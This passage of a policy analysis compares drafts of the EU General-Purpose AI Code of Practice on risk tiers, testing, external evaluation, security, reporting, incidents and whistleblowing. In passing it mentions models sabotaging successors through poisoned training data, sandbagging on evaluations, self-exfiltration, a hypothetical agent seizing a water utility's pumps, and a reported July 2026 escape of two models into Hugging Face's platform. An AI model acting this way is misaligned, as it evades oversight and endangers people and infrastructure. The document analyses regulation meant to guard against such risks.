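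Even so, the definition does not fully explain the change. The definition was the same in December 2024, when the chairs included discrimination in their list even though they named specificity as one of their considerations. They may have later decided that they had misread the definition, but they did not say so.

The chairs also applied the test unevenly. Weaker models can write propaganda and help with simple hacking too, but the chairs kept those risks by limiting them to what advanced models add, with phrases such as "large-scale sophisticated" attacks and "significantly enhancing" the capability to persuade. They could have kept discrimination in the same way, by limiting it to decisions that only the most advanced models can take over. This would have respected the Act's wording and still made every signatory examine discrimination.

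The definition of systemic risk leaves room for interpretation. In a paper presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis finds terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. Under the final text, providers are the first to judge what those terms mean for their own models.

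### Do other laws cover the rest?

The chairs' second reason is legally weaker, because the definition makes no exception for risks that other rules address. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and both stayed on the list. The strength of the chairs' reason as a policy argument depends on the harm.

The chairs' case is strongest on privacy, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly to a company that trains a model on personal data. CDT accepts that several GDPR duties are relevant, but points out that how they apply to AI models is still under discussion. The European Data Protection Board wants authorities to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. It also leaves the choice of safeguards largely to providers, and the Code could have made those choices more uniform.

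Hiring is a fairly good case too. The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, so its maker must manage risks to fundamental rights. That company knows what the product is for and can test it on realistic job applications. CDT objects that this duty covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information, so bias inside someone else's model could fall outside it. That objection goes a little too far, since the company could hide applicants' ages, compare the rankings of different groups or choose another model. But it can't retrain the model, and it may know little about how the provider tested it. Civil-society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that providers could refuse to share information about risks they had not selected.

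The reply fails for uses that no list mentions. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the Act's rules on AI systems are based on lists of prohibited practices and critical domains. A general chatbot that regularly advised women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience would probably be on neither list, although it could affect far more people than any single hiring product.

The other two laws the chairs named are of little help. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not cover a company that only sells access to a model. The Digital Markets Act regulates the market power of designated "gatekeepers" and does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

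Testing the model itself for bias is also practical, because it could find a common fault once instead of leaving thousands of companies to search for it separately. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards rather than separately certifying every vehicle with the same engine. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) likewise links the way providers train and fine-tune their models with risks to fundamental rights. But bias in hiring also depends on the instructions an employer gives and the job it wants to fill, so a test of the model can't replace a test of the product.

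The AI Office could still close part of the gap without amending the Code. Signatories must consider information from the office when they list possible risks, and they have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. If the office announced that bias can count as specific to a model's capabilities when it grows with them, some providers of hiring models would have to carry out a full assessment. The chairs, however, had asked the Commission for the opposite guidance. Without guidance, a provider could follow the procedure faithfully and still miss a risk that a court later finds Article 55 covers. 5Rights Foundation similarly warned that leaving these risks out of the third draft could mislead providers about their duties under the Act.

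## Testing, security and the decision to release a model

Once a company knows which risks it must assess, it has to set limits for them, test its model, protect the model from theft and decide whether to release it. The chairs changed these duties in every round, sometimes making them stronger and sometimes weaker. In this section, "stronger" and "weaker" mean relative to the previous version, unless the sentence names another.

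### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Risk tiers let a company decide in advance what it will do if a model becomes more dangerous. For cyberattacks, a low tier might describe a model that helps a novice write simple malicious software, while a high tier might describe a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself.

The European Commission's first draft called for "tiers of severity", including at least one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The chairs had not decided what the tiers should be, and asked participants whether a standard was emerging. The second draft was stronger, in that companies would define an unacceptable tier for every risk they identified, explain how they had chosen it, and leave a "considerable safety margin" in case their tests had underestimated the model.

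The third draft was weaker overall, because the chairs made tiers compulsory only for the four selected risks and dropped the idea of a common scale. But they improved the remaining tiers by requiring them to be "measurable" and related to a harmful outcome. In one of their examples, a model reached the unacceptable tier for loss of control if it sabotaged future models by poisoning their training data.

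The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, no longer requires a company to label any tier unacceptable. The company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached and justify how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a company has three tiers for biological weapons and its new model reaches the third. Under the third draft, the company would already have marked one of the three as unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Under the final text, it has to add a fourth tier and may argue that the third is acceptable. It must explain this to the AI Office in an updated Framework, but it has more room to set the limit after learning how capable the model is.

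The final text also requires less detail about safeguards. The third draft required companies to describe the safeguards for each tier "to the greatest level of detail possible", along with the conditions under which they might fail. The Framework now has to include only "a high-level description" of the safeguards. Companies still report the limitations of their safety measures, but in the Model Report, when the model is almost ready for release.

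Some requirements also became stricter. Companies must now judge whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, which matters if a model comes close to the limit on all four specified risks at once. Their safety margin must allow for improvements made after testing, people circumventing safeguards, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Tiers are now also the default for risks outside those four.

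On balance, this step was still weaker. Tiers are useful mainly because they commit a company to specific safeguards before it has a commercial reason to prefer cheaper ones, and a high-level description does that less well.

### Forecasts of the next tier

Some safeguards don't exist yet, so companies need to know early when they will need them. In the first draft, the chairs asked for "best effort estimates" of when a company expected to develop a model that triggered its risk indicators. The second draft was stronger because it required forecasts for every risk tier the company had not reached, with intermediate milestones. For example, a company might predict that its models would reach a tier in two years and score above 50% on a hacking test a year before that. If a model passed 50% after three months, readers of the forecast would know it had underestimated the pace of progress.

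The third draft's forecasting requirements were about as strict as the second's. The chairs now required forecasts only for tiers defined by a model's capabilities, after respondents pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. But they also asked companies to use "state-of-the-art methods", give numbers where possible, and refine their estimates over time, for instance by comparing them with historical trends.

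The final text weakens the forecasting requirement. A company now has to forecast only when it will exceed the highest tier it has already reached. Its estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", but it doesn't have to give numbers even where it can, and the text drops the provision on checking estimates against past trends. If a new model jumps two tiers, the company may never have forecast when it would reach the upper one.

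A Model Report must include an outlook on the next six months of development, which makes up for part of this loss. Six months is enough to plan a round of tests, but probably not to develop a safeguard that researchers are still working on.

### When testing happens

All four versions provide for testing during development as well as before release. The first two drafts based their example schedules on effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in algorithms. In the first draft, companies would collect evidence at "regular milestones", such as every fourfold increase in effective compute. The second draft suggested every two- to fourfold increase, with wider gaps early in training than later.

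Suppose effective compute rises 16-fold after an initial check. Checking at every fourfold increase would mean two further checks, at 4 and 16 times the starting level, while checking at every doubling would mean four, at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times.

| Version | Trigger for testing during training | Checks over a 16-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Regular milestones, such as every fourfold increase | 2 |
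| Second draft | Pre-defined milestones, such as every two- to fourfold increase | 2 to 4 |
| Third draft | Milestones based on compute, stages of development or test scores | 2 to 4 if the company follows the compute example |
| Final text | "Appropriate trigger points" that the company chooses and justifies | No set number |

The spacing between testing milestones determines how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. If a model crosses a risk tier at 5 times the starting level of training, a company that tests at each doubling can find out at 8 times that level, while one that tests at each fourfold increase has to wait until 16 times. By then, the model has had more than three times as much training as when the ability appeared.

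However, the multiples were only examples in every draft that used them, so the final text did not remove a binding number. Compute is an incomplete guide to risk, because a model can become more dangerous when the company fine-tunes it or connects it to the internet. The chairs addressed this in the third draft by adding milestones such as giving more people access to the model. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues also mention time and the computing power a model uses when answering.

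The requirements for the training period became stronger from the first draft to the second, and again in the third. Under the European Commission's third draft, companies would set milestones before training started. At each one, they would check whether the model might reach a risk tier for which they lacked adequate safeguards before the next milestone. If so, they would need to have those safeguards ready before it did. They would also need procedures for spotting changes that "warrant pausing development".

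The final text is weaker on this point. Companies must still act if they can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, but the rule no longer applies milestone by milestone. The tests at trigger points are "lighter-touch", may be automated, and "need not adhere" to the detailed rules on rigour. If a result is worrying, the company must test more widely or carry out a full assessment. This is a sensible way to save effort, provided the lighter tests are good enough to detect the risks that need further testing.

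The timing of the full assessment also changed. Under the second draft, companies would assess a model before deploying it "internally or externally". The final text requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market but sets no equivalent deadline for internal use. A company could therefore let its own staff work with a powerful new model for months after only lighter tests. It has committed not to proceed with the "use" of a model whose risks are unacceptable, which the glossary defines to include its own use, but it may not yet have enough evidence to judge those risks well.

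The requirements that apply after a model's release, by contrast, became weaker. The third draft dropped the six-monthly assessments that both early drafts required. The final text is stronger than the third draft because companies must update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months, based on a full assessment. It is still weaker than the second draft because it exempts unchanged models and those that a more capable model will follow within a month.

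### How rigorous the tests must be

The first draft required "best-in-class evaluations" with "high scientific rigour", but the chairs were still asking participants how to put that rigour into practice. The second draft was stronger because it specified how to do this. Tests had to have high validity and be repeatable by others. Companies would review their methods every six months and discard those that no longer worked, such as benchmarks on which every model scored near the maximum.

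The third draft was stronger still. It held tests to the standard of a paper accepted by a major conference or leading journal. The chairs dropped that comparison from the final text in July. They kept the requirements for validity and reproducibility, but made peer review only one of several ways to show that a test is reproducible. An outside standard would have helped a regulator with few technical staff, which could have asked academic reviewers whether a result met it. But conferences reward novelty as well as care, and the best test for a biological weapons risk may be too dangerous to publish.

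The final text sets more practical conditions for good testing than the first two drafts. It describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Testers need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years of work in the field. They also need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

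Companies must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If criminals could retrain a downloadable model to remove its refusals, the company can't rely on tests of the version that refuses. The second draft contained the same idea, but on sandbagging it only required companies to "strive" to use suitable methods, which is weaker than the final text.

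The final text gives companies more freedom in how they express their estimates of harm. Under the third draft, they would have given quantitative estimates "where possible and appropriate", along with systemic risk indicators. The final text drops those indicators and allows the estimate to be a qualitative score such as "moderate". The risk tiers must be measurable, so a company still needs some evidence of which tier its model has reached.

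The final text is therefore weaker on rigour than the third draft. It is still stronger than the second, even though it no longer has the numerical targets, because companies would only "aim" to meet the second draft's central standard.

### Testing by external evaluators

| Version | Rule before release | When a company may do without |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | No stated exception, but the wider duty applied "as appropriate" |
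| Second draft | External assessment of a risk if the company can't show that the model adds no risk to those on the EU market, or if it lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself | Neither condition applies, or a good-faith search finds no qualified assessor |
| Third draft | External risk assessments, including tests of the model | The model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" under set criteria |
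| Final text | Tests by qualified external evaluators, in addition to the company's own | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or a search finds no qualified evaluator |

The second draft was narrower than the first, but much clearer. In the European Commission's text, the chairs explained that some respondents had wanted stricter requirements, while others had wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were still few qualified assessors. The two conditions were a compromise between these positions.

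The third draft was stronger because it required a company to obtain an external assessment unless it could show that its model was safe enough. Before, a company needed one only if one of two conditions applied. WITNESS saw the third draft as a retreat from third-party evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the safeguards in general "considerably diluted from the first draft", but welcomed changes that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude". The Institute was right about those changes when the third draft is compared with the second.

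The final text is somewhat weaker than the third draft, since it requires outside testing of the model but no longer requires an outside assessment of its risks as a whole. The rules on testing narrow this difference because they also cover the effectiveness of the company's safety measures, so an outside team can try to break the safeguards as well as measure what the model can do.

The duty's effect depends mainly on the exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer". In the third draft, the chairs introduced a similar idea for reusing earlier risk analysis, and warned that too broad a definition "would potentially open a big loop-hole". They limited it to models derived directly, for example by fine-tuning, from one that had already gone through the Code's process.

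The category in the final text is broader in two ways. The new model does not have to be derived from the reference model. The reference model can also be one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The remaining conditions are fairly strict. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The conditions apply to each risk separately, so a model that is better at hacking but no better at biology still needs external evaluators for the risk of cyberattacks. A company's most capable new model will usually fail the benchmark condition on at least one risk, so the exception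 mostly applies to models for which outside testing matters least.

In one respect, the final text is clearly stronger than the second draft. Under the second draft, a company whose model was about as capable as a rival's online-only model could have avoided external testing by producing "sufficient evidence" that its own model added nothing to the risks already on the market. The final text requires the company to know enough about the other model's design, abilities and safeguards to support the comparison. A company knows this about its own models and can find it out for some openly released ones, but it would struggle to do so for a rival's closed model.

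The exception for a failed search is also slightly tighter. Both versions require the company to start looking early, and the final text adds the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Under the second draft, a company that found nobody would rely on its own assessment and justify this in the Model Report. Under the final text, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A company can still use the exception by rejecting every applicant, since it decides who is "adequately qualified", but it then has less evidence for the high confidence it must claim in its own results.

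### Conditions for not proceeding

The first draft was weakest on the most important decision, whether to stop developing or deploying a model. Companies would write down the conditions for stopping, but they could also write down how to continue anyway, including through "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". A company could have found a risk intolerable and still released the model because it expected the benefits to be larger.

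The second draft was stronger because the chairs removed that route. To resume after stopping, a company would have to add safeguards and then show that the risk was below the unacceptable level. The chairs still encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits when explaining a release, and made clear that companies did not need permission from a government or any other outside body. The third draft was about equally strong. Companies would describe the conditions for stopping and the steps they would take, such as falling back on another model, and the comparison with their risk criteria would "inform the decision".

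The final text is stronger than the earlier drafts because it states the rule for when a company may go ahead. Companies "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. In the earlier drafts, a company committed to writing conditions into its Framework and implementing them, so if it wrote vague conditions, its obligation would have been vague too. Under the final text, the company still sets its own criteria, but it has to justify why they keep the risk acceptable, and the text does not list expected benefits as a reason for going ahead.

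The final text omits two useful provisions from earlier drafts. One would have required companies to plan in advance how they would shut a model down. Without a plan, a shutdown could take longer if thousands of businesses depended on the model. The other concerned risks already below a company's limit. The first draft asked how the company would minimise risk "beyond that" level, and the second and third drafts called for appropriate reductions below it. Under the second draft, a company that could halve an acceptable risk with a cheap filter would have had to consider whether leaving the filter out was appropriate. The final text requires safeguards only to the extent that they make the risk acceptable.

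### Security against theft

Strict release decisions offer little protection if someone steals the model first, because anyone with its weights can run it without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards.

The first draft set no level of security. The chairs listed types of protection, which were to be proportionate to the risk, and asked participants which standards to apply. The second draft was stronger because it adopted a benchmark from RAND, an American research organisation that has defined security levels for model weights. Companies would meet level 3 (SL3), which is meant to stop "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors" and insiders. If they expected a state to try to steal the model, they were "encouraged" to aim for level 4 or above.

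The chairs went further in the third draft, requiring companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and, under conditions set out in the measures, higher levels. In one of the chairs' examples, a company would need SL4 before its model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a state's hacking organisation, but the chairs acknowledged that the necessary protections "do not yet exist". A company that adopted this example would have had to keep its model below that capability tier until they did.

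In the final text, Samwald and colleagues name no RAND level that companies must reach. Each company defines a "Security Goal" listing the attackers it intends to stop, but its choice is limited because the list must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. SL3 is meant to stop roughly this kind of attacker, so the minimum stayed about the same even though the text no longer mentions SL3.

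Above that minimum, the final text is weaker than the third draft. Companies must also plan for "other expected threat actors", which would include a foreign intelligence service if they expected one to attack. But companies decide which attackers to expect, and the text doesn't specify how much protection they must provide against them. It is still slightly stronger than the second draft, which only encouraged protection against states.

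The scope of protection shrank as well:

- The second and third drafts covered unreleased algorithmic insights, which could help a thief build a similar model. The detailed protections in the final text concentrate on the model's weights.
- Under the second draft, protections applied from before training. Companies may now introduce them in stages as the model becomes more capable.
- The second draft listed frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text calls for external reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge that.
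- A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The first two drafts had no such exemption, though it is reasonable, since a thief would gain little.

The final text handles insider threats better than the second draft, whose measures against them were background checks and staff training. The final text also treats AI models as possible insiders. Companies have to isolate models to stop them copying themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering.

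### Which changes matter most

| Duty | First to second draft | Second to third draft | Third draft to final text | Final text against second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and acceptance criteria | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Forecasts | Stronger | Equal | Weaker | Weaker |
| Timing of tests | Stronger | Stronger in training, weaker after release | Weaker in training, stronger after release | Weaker |
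| Rigour of tests | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| External evaluators | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Conditions for not proceeding | Stronger | Equal | Stronger | Stronger |
| Security | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | Equal in minimum level, weaker in scope |

Critics can point to losses between the third draft and the final text in nearly every row of the table. Compared with the second draft, the final text places stricter duties on companies when they are about to release a model, but gives them more freedom in the months before that.

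The most valuable gain is the rule that a company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, because that decision draws on the results of all the other tests. The stronger default of external testing is the next most valuable, since it gives the AI Office evidence that the company did not produce alone. The change to shorter forecasts matters less, because long-range forecasts of AI capabilities would have been uncertain anyway.

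The most serious loss is in testing and security before release. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and a model can cause damage while only the company's own staff are using it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's platform. A strict rule on release does not prevent that kind of accident. The AI Office can still limit the effect of this loss. Every Framework has to justify its trigger points, so the Office could reject one that schedules no serious test before a company uses a powerful new model internally.

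## What the AI Office, the public and employees are told

The AI Office can question a company's tests, or its decision to release a model, only if it knows about them. Under the Code, it can learn about them from the company's reports, reports of serious incidents and employees who come forward. Everyone else depends mostly on what the company publishes.

### Reports to the AI Office

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source on a particular model. The final text (Samwald et al.) requires the company to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also explain how it intends the model to behave and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. It must attach any available reports from external evaluators, as far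 as confidentiality allows.

The report must also contain "all results" of evaluations that help to understand the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a company reports that its model solved only 10% of a set of hacking tasks, for example, the samples might show that a tool in the test environment kept crashing, which would make the low score weak evidence of the model's ability. The second draft did not include such samples in its list of the report's contents.

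The first draft had a different safeguard against misleading reports: companies had to give the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions. This would have barred a company from writing a frank report for its executives and a reassuring one for the AI Office. The chairs dropped the rule in the second draft, partly because they feared that legal departments would control what staff could research.

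That worry is plausible, since researchers write more freely when they don't expect a regulator to read the result. But the rule applied only to the report used to make a decision, and the chairs could have explicitly exempted research notes and drafts. A bigger weakness is that companies could easily have evaded the rule. Executives could have made the decision after a conversation or a few slides, and the company could then have filed a carefully edited report as the internal one.

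Under the final text, the company must describe in the Model Report how it reached its decision. It must also keep track of its "key decisions" on risk and show them to the AI Office on request. This is a little weaker than the original rule, because the office has to suspect that something is missing before it asks.

The change in timing matters more. In the table, "release" means placing the model on the EU market.

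| Version | Deadline for the Model Report | Other information due before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Ahead of the decision it concerns, in particular before release | A warning if the company has strong reason to believe a substantial systemic risk might materialise |
| Second draft | By release, with companies encouraged to send it two weeks earlier | The current Framework, and whether the company considers it adequate for the model |
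| Third draft | On release | An early report on the model, four weeks after notifying the Commission |
| Final text | By release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | The Framework, which the company must confirm at least two weeks before release |

The chairs moved the report's deadline to the day of release because providers feared that an earlier one would amount to prior approval. But the AI Office could have read the report two weeks early and asked questions without the power to stop the release.

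The third draft's early report would have preserved some of this advance notice. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from the provider side in the German parliament's lobby register, says the report would cover forecasts of the model's capabilities, its potential systemic risks, and plans for assessing and reducing them. The paper called for removing the report, arguing that training would usually be unfinished and that the report would give a misleading picture. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft's mechanism for sharing information before deployment and wanted it made more robust.

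The final text has no such report on an individual model. The AI Office does get access to the company's Framework within five business days of its confirmation, about a week before a release at the latest, but a Framework describes the company's general approach. Early test results can mislead, as the paper argued, but that is a weaker objection to sharing forecasts and test plans, which are most useful before testing ends.

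The final text also allows a delay that none of the drafts mentioned in their deadlines. A company may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the evaluation results, the samples or the description of safeguards. For up to three weeks, the office may therefore have a company's reasons for considering its model safe but not the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's overview describes the report as due "prior to release", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

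The rules on updates are more demanding. A company must revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or because researchers have developed much better tests. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before offering the changed version. In other cases it must do so within "a reasonable amount of time". The company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

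An earlier provider-side paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, asked the chairs to replace six-monthly Framework assessments with updates after major shifts in a model's risk. The chairs adopted updates triggered by changes in risk but also kept a six-month interval for each company's most capable models, with exceptions.

The AI Office gets a fuller report than it would have under the second draft, and clearer rules on keeping it current, which outweighs the possible three-week delay. But it has lost the chance, which the first draft gave it, to read the evidence before the public can use the model.

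### What companies publish

The European Commission's first draft would have required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. Providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs replied that they had eased the duty by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was small, and by letting them publish model cards or system cards instead. Developers typically publish these cards alongside such models.

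However, the first draft already allowed the same redactions in nearly the same words. The real concession was letting companies publish a model card instead of the report. The European Commission's second draft was also stricter in one respect, because its KPIs proposed that companies publish a new Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of release.

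The chairs made publication conditional in the third draft, and it remained so in the final text. The duty now works as follows:

- A company publishes only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".
- What it publishes is a summary of its Framework and Model Reports, and of any updates. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards.
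- It may remove details that would make its safeguards less effective, and it may remove sensitive commercial information.
- It need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or a summary of its Framework if all its models are.

The provision on commercial information is weaker than it looks, because the final text drops a balancing test that was in the first two drafts. Under those drafts, a company could withhold such information only if the harm from disclosing it was disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company that didn't want rivals to know how many experts it employed to test for biological weapons risks, for example, would have had to weigh its interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing how thorough the tests were.

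Much also depends on what "necessary" means, and the company is the first to decide. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that hospitals use, publishing this may well be necessary so that hospitals can strengthen their defences. If only the developer can reduce a risk, the company could argue that its report to the AI Office is enough. The groups that protested in July 2025 argued that outsiders can find mistakes in a company's reasoning. But outsiders can't point out mistakes in an assessment they haven't seen, so it's hard to prove in advance that publication is necessary.

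WITNESS had objected to the third draft's weaker disclosure duties. It called the final text more balanced than the drafts but remained concerned that the private sector's interests had come before civil society's requests.

Participants heard in July that the Act offers no legal basis for a duty to publish. This argument has some force, because Article 55 does not mention informing the public. But the final text still requires companies to publish where this is necessary to deal with a risk, so the chairs must have thought the Act allowed that much. The early drafts had required companies to publish unless they had a good reason not to. Reversing that default is the clearest weakening of any of the Code's rules on sharing information.

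### Serious incidents and near misses

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report such incidents "without undue delay". The first two drafts set no deadline in days. The second explained only that undue delay depended on the incident's severity, whether it was ongoing, and whether anyone could respond to it.

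The final text sets a deadline for each class of harm. Most match the deadlines that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software, as summarised in BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*. The European Commission (2025) points out in its draft guidance on Article 73 that the article imposes a separate duty.

| Harm | First report under the Code | Article 73 |
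|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for widespread infringements |

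The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down part of a power grid on 1 March, and the police tell the company on 10 March that its model was used. The company's first report is due by 12 March. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, so the next is due by 9 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, its final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due by 31 July. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

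These deadlines make the duty stricter. Under the second draft, a company could have defended a three-week delay by saying it was still investigating, but under the final text it would need "exceptional circumstances". The commitment still requires reporting without undue delay, so the deadlines don't entitle companies to wait.

The duty became stricter in two other ways. The second draft had companies focus on finding incidents that were easier to identify, and its list left out breaches of fundamental rights. Those breaches now have a 15-day deadline. Companies must also keep their records for at least five years, up from three in the third draft. The chairs explain in a recital that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they know anything has gone wrong. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting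 template that follows the Code's requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, are the exception to this trend. For example, an AI agent might gain control of a water utility's pumps and an engineer might cut it off in time. Under the first draft, companies would have set up processes for reporting near misses as well as serious incidents. In the second draft, the chairs only encouraged this for near misses. They described the change as fixing a discrepancy in the first draft, where the measure covered only serious incidents but the more detailed provision below it also included near misses. They could equally have fixed it by adding near misses to the measure.

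The provider-side paper on the third draft objected that companies would again have to track, document and report near misses. It argued that the scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final text does not require a separate report on a near miss, but a company's report on a serious incident must include data on any near misses likely to be connected with it. A company may also have to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report after a near miss.

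In the water utility example, the AI Office would therefore hear about the agent only if the developer decided that the event seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. The paper was right that Article 55 requires reports only on serious incidents, but near misses can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt. The final text is stricter than the second draft on incidents as a whole, but the first draft would have given the AI Office earlier warning.

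### Whistleblowing

The AI Office may need employees to tell it what a company has left out of its reports. The chairs gave whistleblowing its own measure in the first draft and a long commitment in the second. Under the second draft, a company would have had to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers to report in writing or orally, and choose an impartial person to handle the reports. That person would have had to acknowledge each one within seven days and give feedback within three months.

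Most of the whistleblower commitment was already law. The chairs wrote in the second draft that they were highlighting the most significant duties in the EU's whistleblower directive because several stakeholders had asked them to repeat these in the Code. When the commitment was removed, employees covered by the directive therefore lost a reminder and a second way to enforce the rules, but kept their rights.

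Those rights did not apply fully at first. The directive's protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The duties on general-purpose models had begun a year earlier. A firm commitment in the Code would have been most useful during that year, when an employee who reported a breach might have had to rely on other EU laws, such as those on product safety.

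The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025, which the chairs had called for in July. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also lets them answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.

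According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies and gave the office some advice on the channel, considers these protections promising but could not verify how they work in practice.

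The directive protects only people who report breaches of the law. They don't need proof, but they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. An employee worried about a danger that the company has assessed and accepted under its own criteria may not be covered, because there may be no breach to report. The directive also protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Someone working in California can use the AI Office's channel, but has no EU protection if the employer finds out and fires them.

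The third draft would have helped in both situations. Under the European Commission's text, companies promised not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and the promise was not limited to breaches of the law or to workers in the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the draft's whistleblower protections as "seemingly stripped back", but for an American employee with safety concerns, this commitment was probably more useful than the second draft's long list of duties from a European directive.

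The final text reduces that promise to an example of a healthy risk culture, so the Future of Life Institute's overview overstates the Code when it lists "protections for whistleblowers" among the things companies must ensure. The directive still applies, so the Code didn't need to repeat it, but that doesn't explain why the chairs weakened a promise that went further than the directive.

Other laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects people who report violations of that law or specific and substantial dangers to the public, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme may also protect US employees whose company has misled its shareholders. But the AI Office can't enforce these US protections. If a US company punished an employee for warning the office about a dangerous model, the office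 could treat this as a sign of a poor risk culture, and the company could point to its staff surveys and published whistleblower policy in response.

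## Documentation and copyright

Critics also said that the chairs had weakened the chapters on transparency and copyright, which also apply to general-purpose models without systemic risk. The transparency chapter, which mostly covers model documentation, drew few protests, but authors, publishers, musicians and picture agencies objected to most of the copyright measures in the third draft.

### From a table to a form

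The European Commission's second draft had a long table of the information that providers would record. Each item was for the authorities, for companies that build the model into their own products ("downstream providers"), or for both. In the third draft, Nuria Oliver and vice-chair Rishi Bommasani replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which has separate fields for a model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The final text makes the Form optional, but a provider that doesn't use it must still record all the same information.

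The Form is easier to use than the table, but it leaves out several things that providers would have recorded under the second draft:

- the organisations that manage the people who create or label training data, and how many people they employ for this and where
- the share of the data that came from each source
- methods for dealing with copyrighted material in the data
- the names of the provider's web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) and how they treat opt-outs
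- the emissions from training, and the location of the hardware
- for models without systemic risk, the tests the provider ran and their results

Some of these losses matter little. The Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption but not its emissions, and the final copyright chapter restored the details about crawlers. The loss of test results is harder to defend, because Article 53 requires the documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". Providers of the most advanced models report their tests under the safety and security chapter, but any other provider could complete the Form without including the results the Act requires. The third draft's Form also introduced the exemption for providers that lack data on energy use, which later led to the complaint to the Ombudsman.

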